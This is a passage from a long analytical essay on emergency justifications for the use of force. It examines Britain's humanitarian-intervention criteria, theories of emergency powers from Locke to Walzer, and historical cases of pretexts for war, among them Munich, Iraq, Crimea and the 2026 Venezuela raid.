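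**Necessary, proportionate and limited.** The government had a stronger case on this condition. It hit a few selected targets and did not try to overthrow President Bashar al-Assad. But the condition also requires that force serve the relief of suffering and "no other purpose". In a background note on the strikes, also headed *Syria action*, the UK government added the aim of strengthening the worldwide norm against chemical weapons. That is a good cause, and a strike might serve both aims, but punishing one country to deter others is law enforcement, which the British conditions do not allow.

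On balance, the strikes failed the condition on evidence as Britain had worded it. They arguably met the condition on proportionality, but the government did not make a convincing case that it had no alternative. Someone could still think the strikes were justified, given how little force the three countries used and how horrible chemical weapons are, but they would need a different argument from the one Britain published.

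### What a list of criteria can do

Britain's conditions made it easier to criticize Britain. Akande could compare the government's conduct with its own words, which nobody could do with France or the United States. Similarly, a New Statesman writer who admired Blair's five questions from Chicago argued that the invasion of Iraq, which Blair joined four years later, met none of them adequately.

Iraq also shows the limits of such lists. Blair had asked "are we sure of our case?", and in 2003 he was sure. Any leader who has bad intelligence and believes it will pass that test, as will one who is insincere. An essay from the Hoover Institution makes a broader criticism of the United Nations High-level Panel's criteria, which it says ignore the incentives that states respond to. This criticism has much merit, but the panel never promised that governments would obey. It said its guidelines would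 not produce agreement with "push-button predictability", and hoped that they would make consensus in the Council easier and discourage states from bypassing it. The Japan Times commentary adds that without agreed criteria, people will judge the Council by contradictory standards and unauthorized interventions will become more likely.

This is a good argument for criteria that guide the Council, where fifteen members have to persuade each other. It is less convincing when one government writes the conditions, assesses the evidence and declares the conditions met, as Britain did in April 2018. Akande warns that if other states adopted the British position, each could act on its own view of when force was right.

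The most useful criteria are those that outsiders can check, such as whether inspectors have confirmed the facts, whether the government asked for a vote in the UN Security Council or General Assembly, and whether neighbouring countries support the operation. Outsiders can learn much less from a government's assurance that its purpose is humanitarian or its force proportionate. To be believed, a government should put the checkable criteria first and say in advance what findings would lead it not to use force.

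The obvious objection to checking is that people may die during the delay. In Rwanda, a huge number of people would have died in two weeks of waiting. In Douma, the attack was over, and waiting for the inspectors would probably have done little harm, unless Syria had used the time to attack again. So how much checking to demand should depend on how urgent the rescue is, and the government has to show that urgency.

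### The position in 2025 and 2026

The Responsibility to Protect still has wide support in principle. At the General Assembly's 2025 debate, twenty years after the summit, 58 members and the European Union spoke on behalf of 99 countries, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2025 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting*. The Centre also reports that speakers in these annual meetings represented 179 states between 2009 and July 2026. That figure measures participation more than agreement, because it includes states represented by the Group of Friends in Defense of the Charter, whose members include Russia, China and Iran.

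The 2026 debate was mostly about prevention. Luxembourg, speaking for 55 supporters of the principle, said that preventing atrocities could not be "reactive or episodic", according to a United Nations transcript. In remarks delivered by an aide, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that responses to early warnings were often "too little, too late" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for stronger action to prevent mass atrocities* (2026)). He called for collective action in line with the Charter, which does not change the rule on force set at the summit.

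In March 2026, Britain let the United States use British bases against Iranian missile sites. The UK government (2026) based its legal case entirely on self-defence, saying that it was protecting countries in the region that Iran had attacked and that had asked for help. It did not mention humanitarian intervention, even though Iran had killed thousands of protesters two months earlier. This omission doesn't show that Britain has abandoned the doctrine, since a government helping allies under missile attack doesn't need it.

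In *UK Government's legal position on UK's involvement in the Iran crisis*, the British lawyer Alexander Orakhelashvili thought the new statement a significant improvement on the government's arguments over Iraq in 2003 and Syria in 2018. But he objected that striking launch sites after they had fired was closer to reprisal than to self-defence. He also recalled that Britain had changed its legal position before the Iraq war once it lost hope of a new Council resolution, and asked whether political pressure might lead it to do so again.

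## Judging the claim that an emergency suspends the law

A government whose action fails all these tests can still argue that the emergency suspended the law, so no test applies. Philosophers and lawyers developed this idea for emergencies inside one country, where a ruler sets aside laws that normally protect the ruler's own people. Applying it abroad requires care, because most versions assume that somebody can declare the emergency and somebody can judge the ruler afterwards.

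### Locke's prerogative

The English philosopher John Locke gave the most appealing version of this claim in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He used "prerogative" to mean a ruler's power to do what the public good requires when the law gives no instructions, "and sometimes even against it". He argued that rulers need this power because legislatures aren't always sitting, are often too large to act quickly, and can't foresee every accident. For example, it may be right to pull down an innocent person's house to stop a fire spreading from next door, whatever the law says about property.

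The ruler holds this power on trust and may use it only for the people's benefit. Locke thought the people would usually recognize such acts and accept them. But he also quoted a saying that good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because their successors cite what they did as a precedent and use the same power to do harm.

The main weakness is that Locke names nobody who can settle disputes about whether the ruler used the power well. Between a ruler and a legislature that meets only when the ruler summons it, he wrote, "there can be no judge on earth". The people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means revolt. Locke denied that this would cause constant disorder, because he thought people revolt only when the majority feels the harm. But that leaves one harmed person, such as the owner of the demolished house, with little recourse.

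Locke's argument can also support only a government that breaks its own laws to save its own people, not one that destroys property in another country. A ruler has prerogative because the people permit it, and its aim is to preserve "the members of the society", whereas foreigners have given no such permission.

### Schmitt's sovereign

The German lawyer Carl Schmitt also began from the fact that nobody can foresee every emergency, but he reached a much more radical conclusion. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* sets out his argument, which runs roughly like this:

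1. Legal rules don't apply themselves, so somebody has to decide what they require in a particular case.
2. Rules work only in fairly normal conditions. In a civil war, courts that go on applying ordinary law will produce haphazard results and get in the way of ending the war.
3. Nobody can know in advance what an extreme emergency will require, so the law can at most name the person who will deal with it.
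4. That person must be free to suspend the law. Whoever is actually able to do so is the sovereign, even if the constitution doesn't mention them.

Schmitt was right that no constitution can list every measure a government might need, but it doesn't follow that an emergency must suspend the law entirely. The law can still specify who may declare an emergency, how long it lasts, who can overrule the declaration, and what remains forbidden throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many Western democracies seem to have nobody who could suspend the whole legal order, and it would be odd to conclude that they have no legal order.

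The last step is also mistaken because having the power to act does not give a state the right to act. A state that relies on Schmitt to defend an attack has shown only that it was strong enough to carry it out.

Schmitt's political record is relevant here. He sided with the Nazis after they took power in 1933 and became known as the regime's "Crown Jurist". He campaigned to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. When Hitler had political opponents murdered in 1934, Schmitt defended the killings, arguing that in a moment of danger the Führer created law directly as the nation's supreme judge. Academic rivals pushed him out of his influential position in 1936, and he never repented.

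Sympathetic scholars reply that his work of the 1920s and early 1930s can be separated from all this. They can point out that in 1932 he wanted to keep parties that meant to destroy the constitution from competing for power. His crimes don't refute his argument, but the argument is itself part of the problem, because if the sovereign decides what counts as an emergency, nobody can say that the sovereign has invented one.

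### Agamben's warning

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben accepted much of Schmitt's description but presented it as a warning. In *State of Exception* (2003), he argued that governments now use exceptional powers as a normal way of governing. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, for instance, Hitler's government suspended basic rights by emergency decree and never repealed the decree, so Nazi Germany spent twelve years in a legal state of exception. Agamben saw the same logic in the American detention of terrorism suspects after 2001, whom Washington treated as neither prisoners of war nor ordinary defendants.

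The pattern Agamben describes is real, and even people who disagree with him about nearly everything else have noticed it. But he offers no way to tell a justified emergency measure from an abuse. Someone who suspects every emergency will sometimes be right, but will badly misjudge the real ones. In February 2020, Agamben dismissed Italy's first Covid-19 restrictions as an irrational response to a supposed epidemic. Within weeks, hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed.

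### Rome and Rossiter's conditions

The Roman Republic had an emergency office, the dictatorship. A consul, usually at the Senate's request, named a dictator for up to six months to deal with a particular crisis. The dictator could use force outside the ordinary law, but only to defend the existing constitution.

Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, took Rome as his starting point in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), which also examined how Germany, France, Britain and the United States had governed in crises. He drew up eleven conditions for emergency rule. The most important can be put like this:

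- Emergency rule must be indispensable for preserving the state and its constitution.
- The people who will hold the powers must not decide when the emergency begins or when it ends.
- The government must provide for the end of emergency rule before starting it.
- It must not invade any right more than the particular crisis requires, and its measures must not be permanent.
- Those who used the powers must answer for what they did.

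These conditions are sensible, but somebody has to enforce them. Sulla and Julius Caesar both took the Roman dictatorship without its time limit. Germany's constitution of 1919 let the president take emergency measures but allowed parliament to cancel them. When parliament canceled a set of measures in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it and issued them again. Locke had described a similar situation, in which the body that ought to check the ruler depends on the ruler for its existence.

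The second condition is the most useful for judging action abroad, because a state that acts unilaterally has usually declared the emergency itself and will also decide when it is over.

### Gross: break the law openly, then face the public

Rossiter wanted to bring emergency powers inside the constitution. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Gross thinks this is dangerous because the special powers spread into ordinary law and stay there. Gross would leave the rules as they are and accept that officials will sometimes break them.

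Gross uses the familiar example of a bomb in a crowded shopping mall and a prisoner who knows where it is. He would keep the ban on torture absolute, but he expects that the police would torture the prisoner anyway. In his model, they must then admit what they did and that it was illegal. The public, directly or through its representatives, decides whether to ratify the act or punish it. It might grant immunity by law or re-elect the politician responsible, or it might insist on a resignation or a trial. Officials can't know in advance how the public will decide, and Gross hopes this uncertainty will stop them from breaking the law lightly.

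*Models of extra-legality* (Gross and Ní Aoláin, 2009) distinguishes extra-legality from political realism. Realists say that law is irrelevant in an emergency, whereas Gross wants officials to treat the law as binding even while they break it.

His best example is a naval case. During hostilities with France, the US Congress allowed the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams told captains to seize ships coming from French ports as well. Captain George Little obeyed and captured a Danish vessel, the *Flying Fish*. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the president's order could not make the seizure legal, and Little had to pay damages. Congress reimbursed him in 1807, which spared him the cost of obeying orders and left the Court's rule in place.

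Officials, however, have little reason to confess. Gross himself expects that the police in his example would deny the torture or call it lawful. Abraham Lincoln came close to the model in 1861, when he told Congress that he had taken measures in the Civil War, "whether strictly legal or not", and trusted it to ratify them. By 1864 he was arguing that necessity could make an otherwise unconstitutional measure lawful. Later presidents have preferred the 1864 argument, as Gross acknowledges, and NATO's governments similarly denied having broken the law over Kosovo.

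Ratification can also bring the exception into the law, which the model is meant to prevent. Gross accepts that if the public approves an illegal act, its approval may amount to an informal change in the constitution.

### Dyzenhaus: law can govern an emergency

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks that Gross gives up on law too soon. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006) he argues that legality includes principles, such as fairness and the duty to give reasons, as well as fixed rules. Parliaments, officials and judges can build these principles into institutions designed for emergencies. For example, a special tribunal might examine secret evidence against a terrorism suspect, with a security-cleared lawyer arguing the suspect's side. In his view, officials who act outside the law and hope for forgiveness abandon these controls when people most need them.

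Germany's response to Covid-19 supports him. The political scientist Astrid Séville, in an essay in *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), finds that the restrictions kept a legal basis in Germany's infection control act. Courts reviewed them and sometimes ruled against the government. A pandemic that lasts for years is an easier test than an invasion, though, because courts have time to hear cases.

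Dyzenhaus worries about what he calls "grey holes", where some legal controls exist but are too weak to restrain anyone. He thinks they can be worse than having no law, because they make arbitrary power look lawful. Judges often create them by deferring to the government in a crisis, and this is the main practical objection to his approach.

Many theorists still favor suspending the law when a whole country may perish, because its legal system would perish too. Dill adds that a law permitting whatever the government thought necessary would be no better than a suspended one, since it could neither guide the government's actions nor provide a standard for judging them afterwards. But on this reasoning, suspending the law is legitimate only if the aim is to return to it, so a government cannot justify using an emergency to escape a rule permanently.

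### Walzer's supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer asks instead whether an emergency could ever override a basic moral limit, the ban on deliberately killing civilians. Someone could accept his answer and still think that the law should never make exceptions for emergencies.

Walzer took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill, and his main example is Britain's deliberate bombing of German cities. After France fell in June 1940, Britain had no army on the continent and could strike at Germany itself only with bombers. The bombers were so inaccurate that a city was about the smallest thing they could reliably hit. An official study in 1941 found that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as having attacked their targets had come within five miles of them.

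The danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. Ordinary defeat is not enough. Walzer thought that a Nazi victory was such a danger, and that it was close enough in 1940 and 1941 for the bombing to be defensible if there was no other way to prevent it. By the second half of 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and the excuse no longer applied, but most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that.

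Walzer still holds that the leaders who ordered the early bombing did something terrible and should bear the guilt. After the war Britain denied Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, the honours it gave to other commanders. Walzer reads this as a way of admitting guilt, although it was hard on Harris, who had carried out his government's policy.

The most serious objection is that Walzer favours political communities over persons. He doesn't think a person may kill innocent people to save their own life, but he thinks a government may do so to save a nation. If a nation matters because of the people in it, it is unclear why having a state gives them this right. The Australian philosopher Tony Coady called this a bias in favour of states, since a stateless group facing massacre could make the same claim, and Walzer's readers would probably call its killings terrorism. Walzer later answered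 that a community joins the living to the dead and the unborn, so its destruction is a greater loss than the deaths of its members. That may be true, but the civilians bombed in Hamburg and Cologne also belonged to a community.

Bombing German cities was certain to kill civilians, but nobody knew whether it would do much to prevent a Nazi victory. Walzer accepts that a leader in this position is making a wager, but he doesn't say how likely success must be. A desperate government could therefore use his argument to justify killing a great many people for a very small chance of success.

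### No world sovereign and no world public

Schmitt's theory depends on a sovereign who can suspend the law for everyone and make others accept the decision, and no government has that power over international law. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, finds that international organizations do take emergency powers, but that it is often hard to tell who actually made the decision. An organization's own officials may take the lead, or powerful member states may be working through them. In either case, the most powerful members must at least tolerate the action.

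The UN Security Council comes closest to having a legal right to emergency powers, under Chapter VII of the Charter. This is a problem for a state that claims it can suspend the law by declaring an emergency itself, because UN members have already agreed on who declares one. The state can argue that a veto has blocked the Council, but it would then be claiming a power that states have never granted to any one government, with no time limit and nobody to end it.

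Gross's model needs a public that can ratify or punish an illegal act afterwards, and international affairs has no clear equivalent. If American voters re-elect a president who has bombed another country, they ratify the bombing only for themselves, because the people who were bombed had no vote. The General Assembly is a better substitute, since the injured state has a seat there, but it represents governments and can't impose a punishment. The Security Council could impose one, but not on a permanent member that is willing to use its veto. Its resolution after the Kosovo war dealt with the aftermath and did not ratify the bombing.

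International law has a modest form of ratification, since the Articles on State Responsibility let an injured state waive its claim after the breach. If Corland later agrees that Arvia was right to disable its server, Arvia has little more to fear. The waiver must be freely given, so a government that the attacker has just installed can't give a convincing one. If the breach violated a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression, the victim's forgiveness doesn't settle the matter, because other states also have an interest in the rule.

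Approval after the fact means something only if the state admits what it did, the people it harmed have a real say, and the state faces consequences if approval is refused. Silence from allies meets none of these conditions.

### What becomes of emergency powers

Governments that claim an exception nearly always say it is temporary. The record of international organizations gives mixed evidence on whether to believe them.

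| Body | Emergency power | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council, 2001 | Imposed general counter-terrorism laws on all states | Kept, and extended to other subjects |
| Security Council, after 2001 | Blacklisted terrorism suspects, who had no legal remedy | Cut back after years of protest and court rulings |
| World Health Organization (WHO), 2003 | Issued travel warnings over the SARS virus without the affected states' consent | Made lawful in 2005 |
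| WHO, 2009 | Took emergency measures against swine flu | Restricted after a backlash |

The Security Council adopted its counter-terrorism laws less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, without public debate. Many of them came from a treaty that only a minority of states had ratified. A Colombian diplomat on the Council recalled, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" When the Council used the same power in 2004, over weapons of mass destruction, countries including Brazil, India and Pakistan objected that it had no right to legislate for the world. They lacked the influence to stop it, and by 2014 hardly any government still complained.

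Kreuder-Sonnen explains in the 2019 article why emergency powers tend to last. The strongest states usually gain from them, and the permanent members of the Security Council can veto any attempt to revoke its orders. The laws and practices that follow also serve as precedents for the next emergency measure. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *WHO decides on the exception*, add the idea of an "emergency trap", in which an organization that has emergency powers has more reason to treat further problems as emergencies. Völkerrechtsblog's *The limits of emergency mechanisms* (2014), a reply to them about the Ebola outbreak, accepts that such powers are essential for containing a crisis but warns that thinking in terms of emergencies can mislead.

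The power of strong states can't be the whole explanation. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both the blacklists and the counter-terrorism laws, yet the Council made concessions only on the blacklists. In *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations, Kreuder-Sonnen attributes this to which side had the more convincing argument about proportionality. The blacklists denied named individuals a hearing, which almost everyone regards as a basic right, and by the late 2000s the fear of terrorism had faded. The laws interfered only with the rights of states, and supporters of extending them in 2004 could still point to the risk of terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

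That is persuasive, but the critics of the blacklists also had help from a court. In 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the European measures implementing the sanctions, and the Council made its concessions in response to this and later judgments. It is difficult to separate the effect of the arguments from that of a court that could stop the sanctions from working in much of Europe. Courts don't always help such critics. In 2012 the same court upheld the euro zone's new bailout fund during the debt crisis.

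The blacklists depended on other people to enforce them, which gave those people a way to resist. A state that claims an exception for itself may be open to similar resistance if it needs foreign bases, airspace or money. If it can act without other governments' help, they have much less chance of making it give up the power it claimed.

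## Telling a real emergency from a pretext

Every defence of an emergency action fails if the government invented the emergency. A pretext is a stated justification that misdescribes either the facts or the actor's real aim. A government may tell the truth about a massacre but invade for oil, or it may sincerely want to stop a weapons programme that doesn't exist. Archives, inspectors and inquiries have since established many of the facts in the best-known cases, so we can compare what outsiders knew at the time with what turned out to be true.

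### The Sudetenland, 1938

More than three million German speakers lived in Czechoslovakia, most of them in the border regions known as the Sudetenland. In September 1938 Hitler claimed in *The German Chancellor (Hitler) to President Roosevelt* that Czech terror had driven out 214,000 refugees and left "countless dead", and that the victims' fate allowed no further delay. In a speech that Harvard's Nuremberg archive lists as *German Assurance to Czechoslovakia of 26th September 1938*, he promised that once this problem was solved there would be "no more territorial problems for Germany in Europe".

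The Sudeten Germans had real grievances. Lord Runciman, whom Britain had sent to mediate, reported that month that Czech rule was tactless and discriminatory, but "certainly not 'terroristic'". By then the Czech government had offered the Sudeten German Party nearly everything it had publicly demanded, and the party had broken off the talks. So outsiders already had good reason to doubt Hitler's claim.

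German documents captured in 1945 removed the doubt. Derechos' *Defining International Aggression* includes the Nuremberg judges' conclusion that Hitler had decided by November 1937 to seize Czechoslovakia and was waiting for a suitable moment. Prosecutors also presented evidence, now held by the Nuremberg Trials Project, that the Germans had considered murdering their own envoy in Prague to create an incident.

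At Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Hitler have the Sudetenland. Three weeks later he ordered his army to prepare for the "liquidation of the remainder of Czechoslovakia", according to the part of the judgment published by PHDN, a French history website. German troops occupied Prague in March 1939.

### Iraq, 2003

The United States and Britain said that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Britain's legal case, as Cryer and Simester summarize it, was that the Security Council had implicitly authorized the war. Resolution 678 of 1990 had permitted force to free Kuwait. Britain argued that the 1991 ceasefire only suspended that permission, and that Iraq's failure to disarm, which the Council recorded in Resolution 1441 of November 2002, revived it.

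This argument was weak. Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" and provided for the Council to meet to consider any further breach. The American ambassador assured other members that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers". On 7 March 2003 Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised that a "reasonable case" existed but a new resolution would be safer. Ten days later he told parliament that the war was lawful, without mentioning his doubts. Tony Blair also made a "moral case" based on Saddam Hussein's cruelty, but Britain did not mention humanitarian intervention in its legal case.

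UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since November. They had found no stockpiles, although Iraq had never properly accounted for its old weapons. Also on 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei told the Council that he had no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger were fake. Hans Blix, who led the other inspection team, said the remaining work would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

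The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies sent to find the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The group believed Saddam had hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. The invasion had already toppled him by the time the group reported, and the violence that followed it killed well over 100,000 civilians.

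### Bad faith or honest error

The best evidence that the claims about Iraq's banned weapons were an honest mistake is that German and French intelligence also suspected Iraq had them, though their governments opposed the war. An American commission found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong", but it did not find that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. Inventing stockpiles would also have been foolish, because an invasion would soon reveal that they did not exist.

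Recchia (2016), in *Authorising humanitarian intervention*, explains how sincere governments make such mistakes. Officials settle on a view early, read ambiguous information as confirming it and stop voicing doubts. When this leads a government that wants to rescue people to make their situation worse, Recchia calls it "accidental abuse". The same habits can mislead a government looking for weapons.

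*Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine* (Gurantz, 2024) concludes that the Bush administration misrepresented its intelligence when it claimed that Saddam Hussein was close to having a nuclear bomb and was working with al-Qaeda. Britain's Chilcot inquiry found in 2016 that the British government had presented the threat from Iraq "with a certainty that was not justified".

Most likely, the leaders believed the weapons existed and misled the public about how strong the evidence was. Gurantz warns that leaders can deceive themselves when it suits them, so the line between sincerity and pretext is often unclear. Whether the leaders were sincere matters a great deal for deciding how much blame they deserve, but less for preventing the next mistake, because a few more months of inspections would have exposed either an error or a lie.

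### Georgia, Crimea and Ukraine

Russia had its best case in Georgia, because an attack really had taken place. On the night of 7 August 2008, Georgian forces shelled the capital of South Ossetia, a breakaway region where Russia had peacekeepers. Russia invaded, claiming that Georgia had killed 2,000 civilians and was committing genocide. It invoked the Responsibility to Protect and the defence of its citizens, many of whom had received Russian passports only in the previous few years. *Editorial Comment* calls the protection of these new citizens Russia's key justification.

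An EU inquiry reported in 2009 that Georgia's attack was unlawful and that Russia had been entitled to defend its peacekeepers, but that Russia's advance deep into Georgia went far beyond reasonable defence. The inquiry found no genocide, and Russian investigators had by then counted 162 dead civilians in South Ossetia. Russia had already recognized South Ossetia and Abkhazia as independent. President Dmitry Medvedev argued that Western governments had recognized Kosovo in February 2008 and could not deny the same right to others.

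Radnitz (2022) finds that Vladimir Putin used the same humanitarian argument for Crimea and added grievances against the West. In February 2014, after protests drove Ukraine's president from power, soldiers without insignia took over the peninsula. Putin said Russians there were in danger and at first denied that the soldiers were his. UN monitors found that attacks on ethnic Russians had been "neither systematic nor widespread". A year later, Putin said on television that before the soldiers moved, he had ordered work to begin on "returning Crimea".

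Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March 2014, and Putin cited Kosovo as a precedent that the West had created. The comparison is poor because Yugoslav forces had killed thousands of people in Kosovo, no NATO member annexed it, and it declared independence nearly nine years after the war. Crimea held its referendum under Russian occupation, less than three weeks after the soldiers arrived. After Russia vetoed a resolution in the Security Council, the General Assembly rejected the referendum by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions, as *Uniting for Peace in the Second Cold War* records.

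When Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022, Putin said he was protecting people in the eastern Donbas region from "genocide" and had no plans to occupy Ukrainian territory. UN monitors had counted 25 civilian deaths from the Donbas conflict in all of 2021. Gurantz describes how Russia denied preparing to invade while it massed up to 190,000 troops, and how separatists released a video of a supposed Ukrainian saboteur. In September 2022, Russia declared it was annexing four regions, two of them outside the Donbas.

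Ukraine took the unusual step of asking the International Court of Justice to declare that it had not committed genocide, and that a false accusation of genocide could not justify a war. In March 2022 the judges said they had seen no evidence for Russia's allegation and ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend its military operations. Russia, which had not attended the hearing, kept fighting. In 2024 the Court agreed to decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide, but not whether the invasion broke the Genocide Convention, because even a bad-faith accusation would not in itself breach that treaty.

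### Venezuela, January 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed targets in Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York to face drug charges. Venezuelan officials said the attack killed at least 80 people.

The Trump administration gave several grounds for the raid. Its UN ambassador, Mike Waltz, called it "a law enforcement operation", according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Maduro’s Capture Was Not a Legal “Law Enforcement Operation”* (2026). Reuters' *Legality of US capture of Venezuela's Maduro in focus at United Nations* (2026) reported that the United States also cited Article 51. It had earlier told the Security Council that drug cartels' activities amounted to an armed attack. President Trump said that the United States would "run" Venezuela until a proper transition, and demanded the return of "stolen" oil assets.

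Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela* rejects all of these grounds:

- **Self-defence.** Too many steps separate a drug shipment from an overdose. Most buyers survive, and traffickers lose customers when they die. Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) likewise says that only an assault by military or similar means counts as an armed attack.
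- **Arrest.** A state may not arrest people in another country without that country's consent. When Israeli agents abducted the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the Security Council asked Israel to make reparation. Maduro was also immune from arrest as a sitting head of state.
- **Oil.** Venezuela did take foreign companies' assets unlawfully in 2007, but a state may not use force to recover them.

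*Was Trump's Maduro Operation Illegal?* (Kontorovich 2026) makes the best case for the raid. The United States recognized Edmundo González, who won the 2024 election, as Venezuela's legitimate leader. On this view, removing Maduro did not violate the country's political independence, and a legitimate government can consent to an intervention. Just Security accepts that the election was neither free nor fair, but replies that only a government in effective control can consent. Washington also weakened the argument by making its demands afterwards to Maduro's deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, rather than putting González in charge.

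France's foreign minister said that Maduro's capture "runs counter to the principle of the non-use of force", according to Arab News' *Trump administration’s capture of Maduro raises unease about the international legal framework*. Chatham House later observed that most other governments only called for respect for international law in general terms. On the day of the raid, Trump announced aims that went beyond an arrest.

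### Warning signs, and how they misfire

Certain warning signs recur in these cases. None proves bad faith, and most also appear in Kosovo, where the atrocities were real.

Secret evidence is a reason for suspicion, as it was with Iraq, but governments have good reasons to protect their sources. A government can also cite weak evidence when the emergency is real. Germany publicized Operation Horseshoe, a dubious alleged Serbian plan to expel Kosovo Albanians, while hundreds of thousands of people expelled from Kosovo were crossing the border in front of journalists.

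Shifting reasons are another warning sign. Washington moved between arrest, self-defence and oil within a weekend in January, and its reasons for attacking Iran the next month were no more consistent. But NATO's governments also gave several reasons for the Kosovo war, including regional stability and their own credibility. Goodman (2006), in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War*, notes that political scientists therefore classified it mainly as a foreign policy dispute. Nineteen governments will rarely all give the same reasons. A new reason is more suspicious when it appears because an old one has failed, as when American and British leaders put more emphasis on freeing Iraqis after no weapons were found.

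Aims that grow are a stronger sign of a pretext. Both Hitler and Putin eventually took land outside their original claims. NATO widened its list of targets during the bombing, but in June 1999 it accepted more modest terms than it had demanded in March.

A state can gain from a rescue without using it as a pretext. NATO gained credibility from intervening in Kosovo, and the United States built a large base there. Recchia argues that some self-interest may be desirable, because a state with something at stake is more likely to finish the intervention. A better test than whether the state gained is whether it kept anything the rescue did not require. Russia, for example, annexed Crimea, which was not necessary to protect Russian speakers there.

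Recchia also argues that a state that refuses outside vetting "inherently raises questions about its purpose". NATO refused a Security Council vote. But international monitors had worked in Kosovo for months before the war, and Yugoslavia turned away the war crimes prosecutor who came to investigate the killings at Račak. Refusing a vote is weaker evidence of a pretext than refusing an investigation, because a government with a good case may still expect a veto.

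The lack of an end date is the least reliable sign of a pretext. Neither Trump's promise to run Venezuela until a transition nor Britain's 2022 plea of necessity had one, but Kosovo looks worse than either by this test because NATO troops are still there. Yet they stay under a UN Security Council mandate, and most people in Kosovo want them.

The most revealing test is to offer the government what it says it wants. Gurantz cites research on governments that make offers they expect the other side to reject, so they can blame it for the war. The greatest danger for these governments is that the other side accepts. In 1914 Serbia accepted nine of Austria-Hungary's ten demands, but Austria-Hungary declared war anyway. NATO, by contrast, stopped bombing once Yugoslavia accepted its terms and began to withdraw.

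This test can be ruinous if the offer is territory. Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications along with the Sudetenland, and could not defend what was left. Offering observers is much safer, because they are useful only to someone whose fear is real. In March 2014 the OSCE, Europe's main security organization, sent military observers to Crimea, and armed men at the checkpoints turned them back.

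### Goodman's argument that a humanitarian claim can restrain

People have worried about humanitarian pretexts for centuries. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius defended wars to protect another ruler's subjects, and wrote in 1625 that a right does not disappear because evil men abuse it. Vattel objected in 1758 that this right would give ambitious rulers "numberless pretexts". Ryan Goodman, an American law professor, argues that legalizing humanitarian intervention would be at least as likely to discourage wars fought for other motives as to encourage them.

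Goodman starts from the fact that governments nearly always want a legal justification for force. If the law allowed the use of force for rescues, some governments would claim to be rescuing people when they were fighting over something else. But officials and voters may come to believe the official reason and hold their leaders to it. Goodman draws on historical studies of leaders who were trapped by their own propaganda in this way.

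Goodman then argues that some justifications are more dangerous than others. In one study of disputes between a major power and a minor one since 1816, the probability of war was about 48 percent for disputes over territory and 12 percent for disputes over a country's government. A leader who justifies action as a rescue may therefore be less likely to end up at war than one who justifies it as recovering lost land.

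Goodman calls these inferences "speculative" because the data had no separate category for humanitarian disputes. Leaders may also fight less often over another country's government than over territory because they care less about it. If so, relabeling a territorial dispute would not make it less likely to lead to war.

A leader's own words can also make peace harder. One of Goodman's examples is Lord Palmerston, Britain's prime minister in the 1850s, who urged his peace negotiators not to make concessions because all England was watching. A leader who has told the public that a genocide is under way will find it just as hard to compromise.

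The public also has to be able to hold the leader to the stated aim. Duck of Minerva observes that Russia addressed its case for Crimea to a domestic and regional audience, much of which relied on Russian state television. Even in democracies, leaders can depart from their stated aims, as they did when protecting Libyan civilians became overthrowing Gaddafi.

The Iraq war partly supports Goodman's argument. Polls found that only small minorities of Americans would have backed an invasion just to save Iraqis from Saddam, so a government limited to that argument would have struggled to win public support for the war. But legalizing humanitarian intervention would not limit governments to one argument. As the American lawyer Jane Stromseth objects, it would offer another justification to a state already determined to fight.

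### Whether abusers needed the precedent

Hitler had no Kosovo precedent to cite and appealed instead to Woodrow Wilson's principle of self-determination. Posner explains Russia's conduct in Georgia and Crimea by strategy, arguing that Putin punishes neighbours that lean towards the West and would have left Crimea alone if Ukraine had kept a pro-Russian government. Posner also thought that Putin did not want to conquer his neighbours. The invasion of 2022 disproved that, but the explanation for Crimea is still plausible. Russia would probably have acted in all three cases even if NATO had never bombed Yugoslavia.

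A precedent can still help an aggressor by weakening the response. An opinion piece from Northwestern University (2014) argues that Putin cared little about the law, but the Europeans and Americans who would organize a response did, so even a weak legal case was useful to him. The 58 abstentions on Crimea are consistent with this, although many governments had other reasons not to offend Russia.

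Putin could use the Kosovo precedent without believing in it. Pacer (2014) points out in *Vladimir Putin’s justification for Russian action in Crimea undermines his previous arguments* that Putin had opposed the interventions in Iraq and Libya. He cited Kosovo largely to accuse the West of hypocrisy, which can embarrass Western governments even if Kosovo created no legal right.

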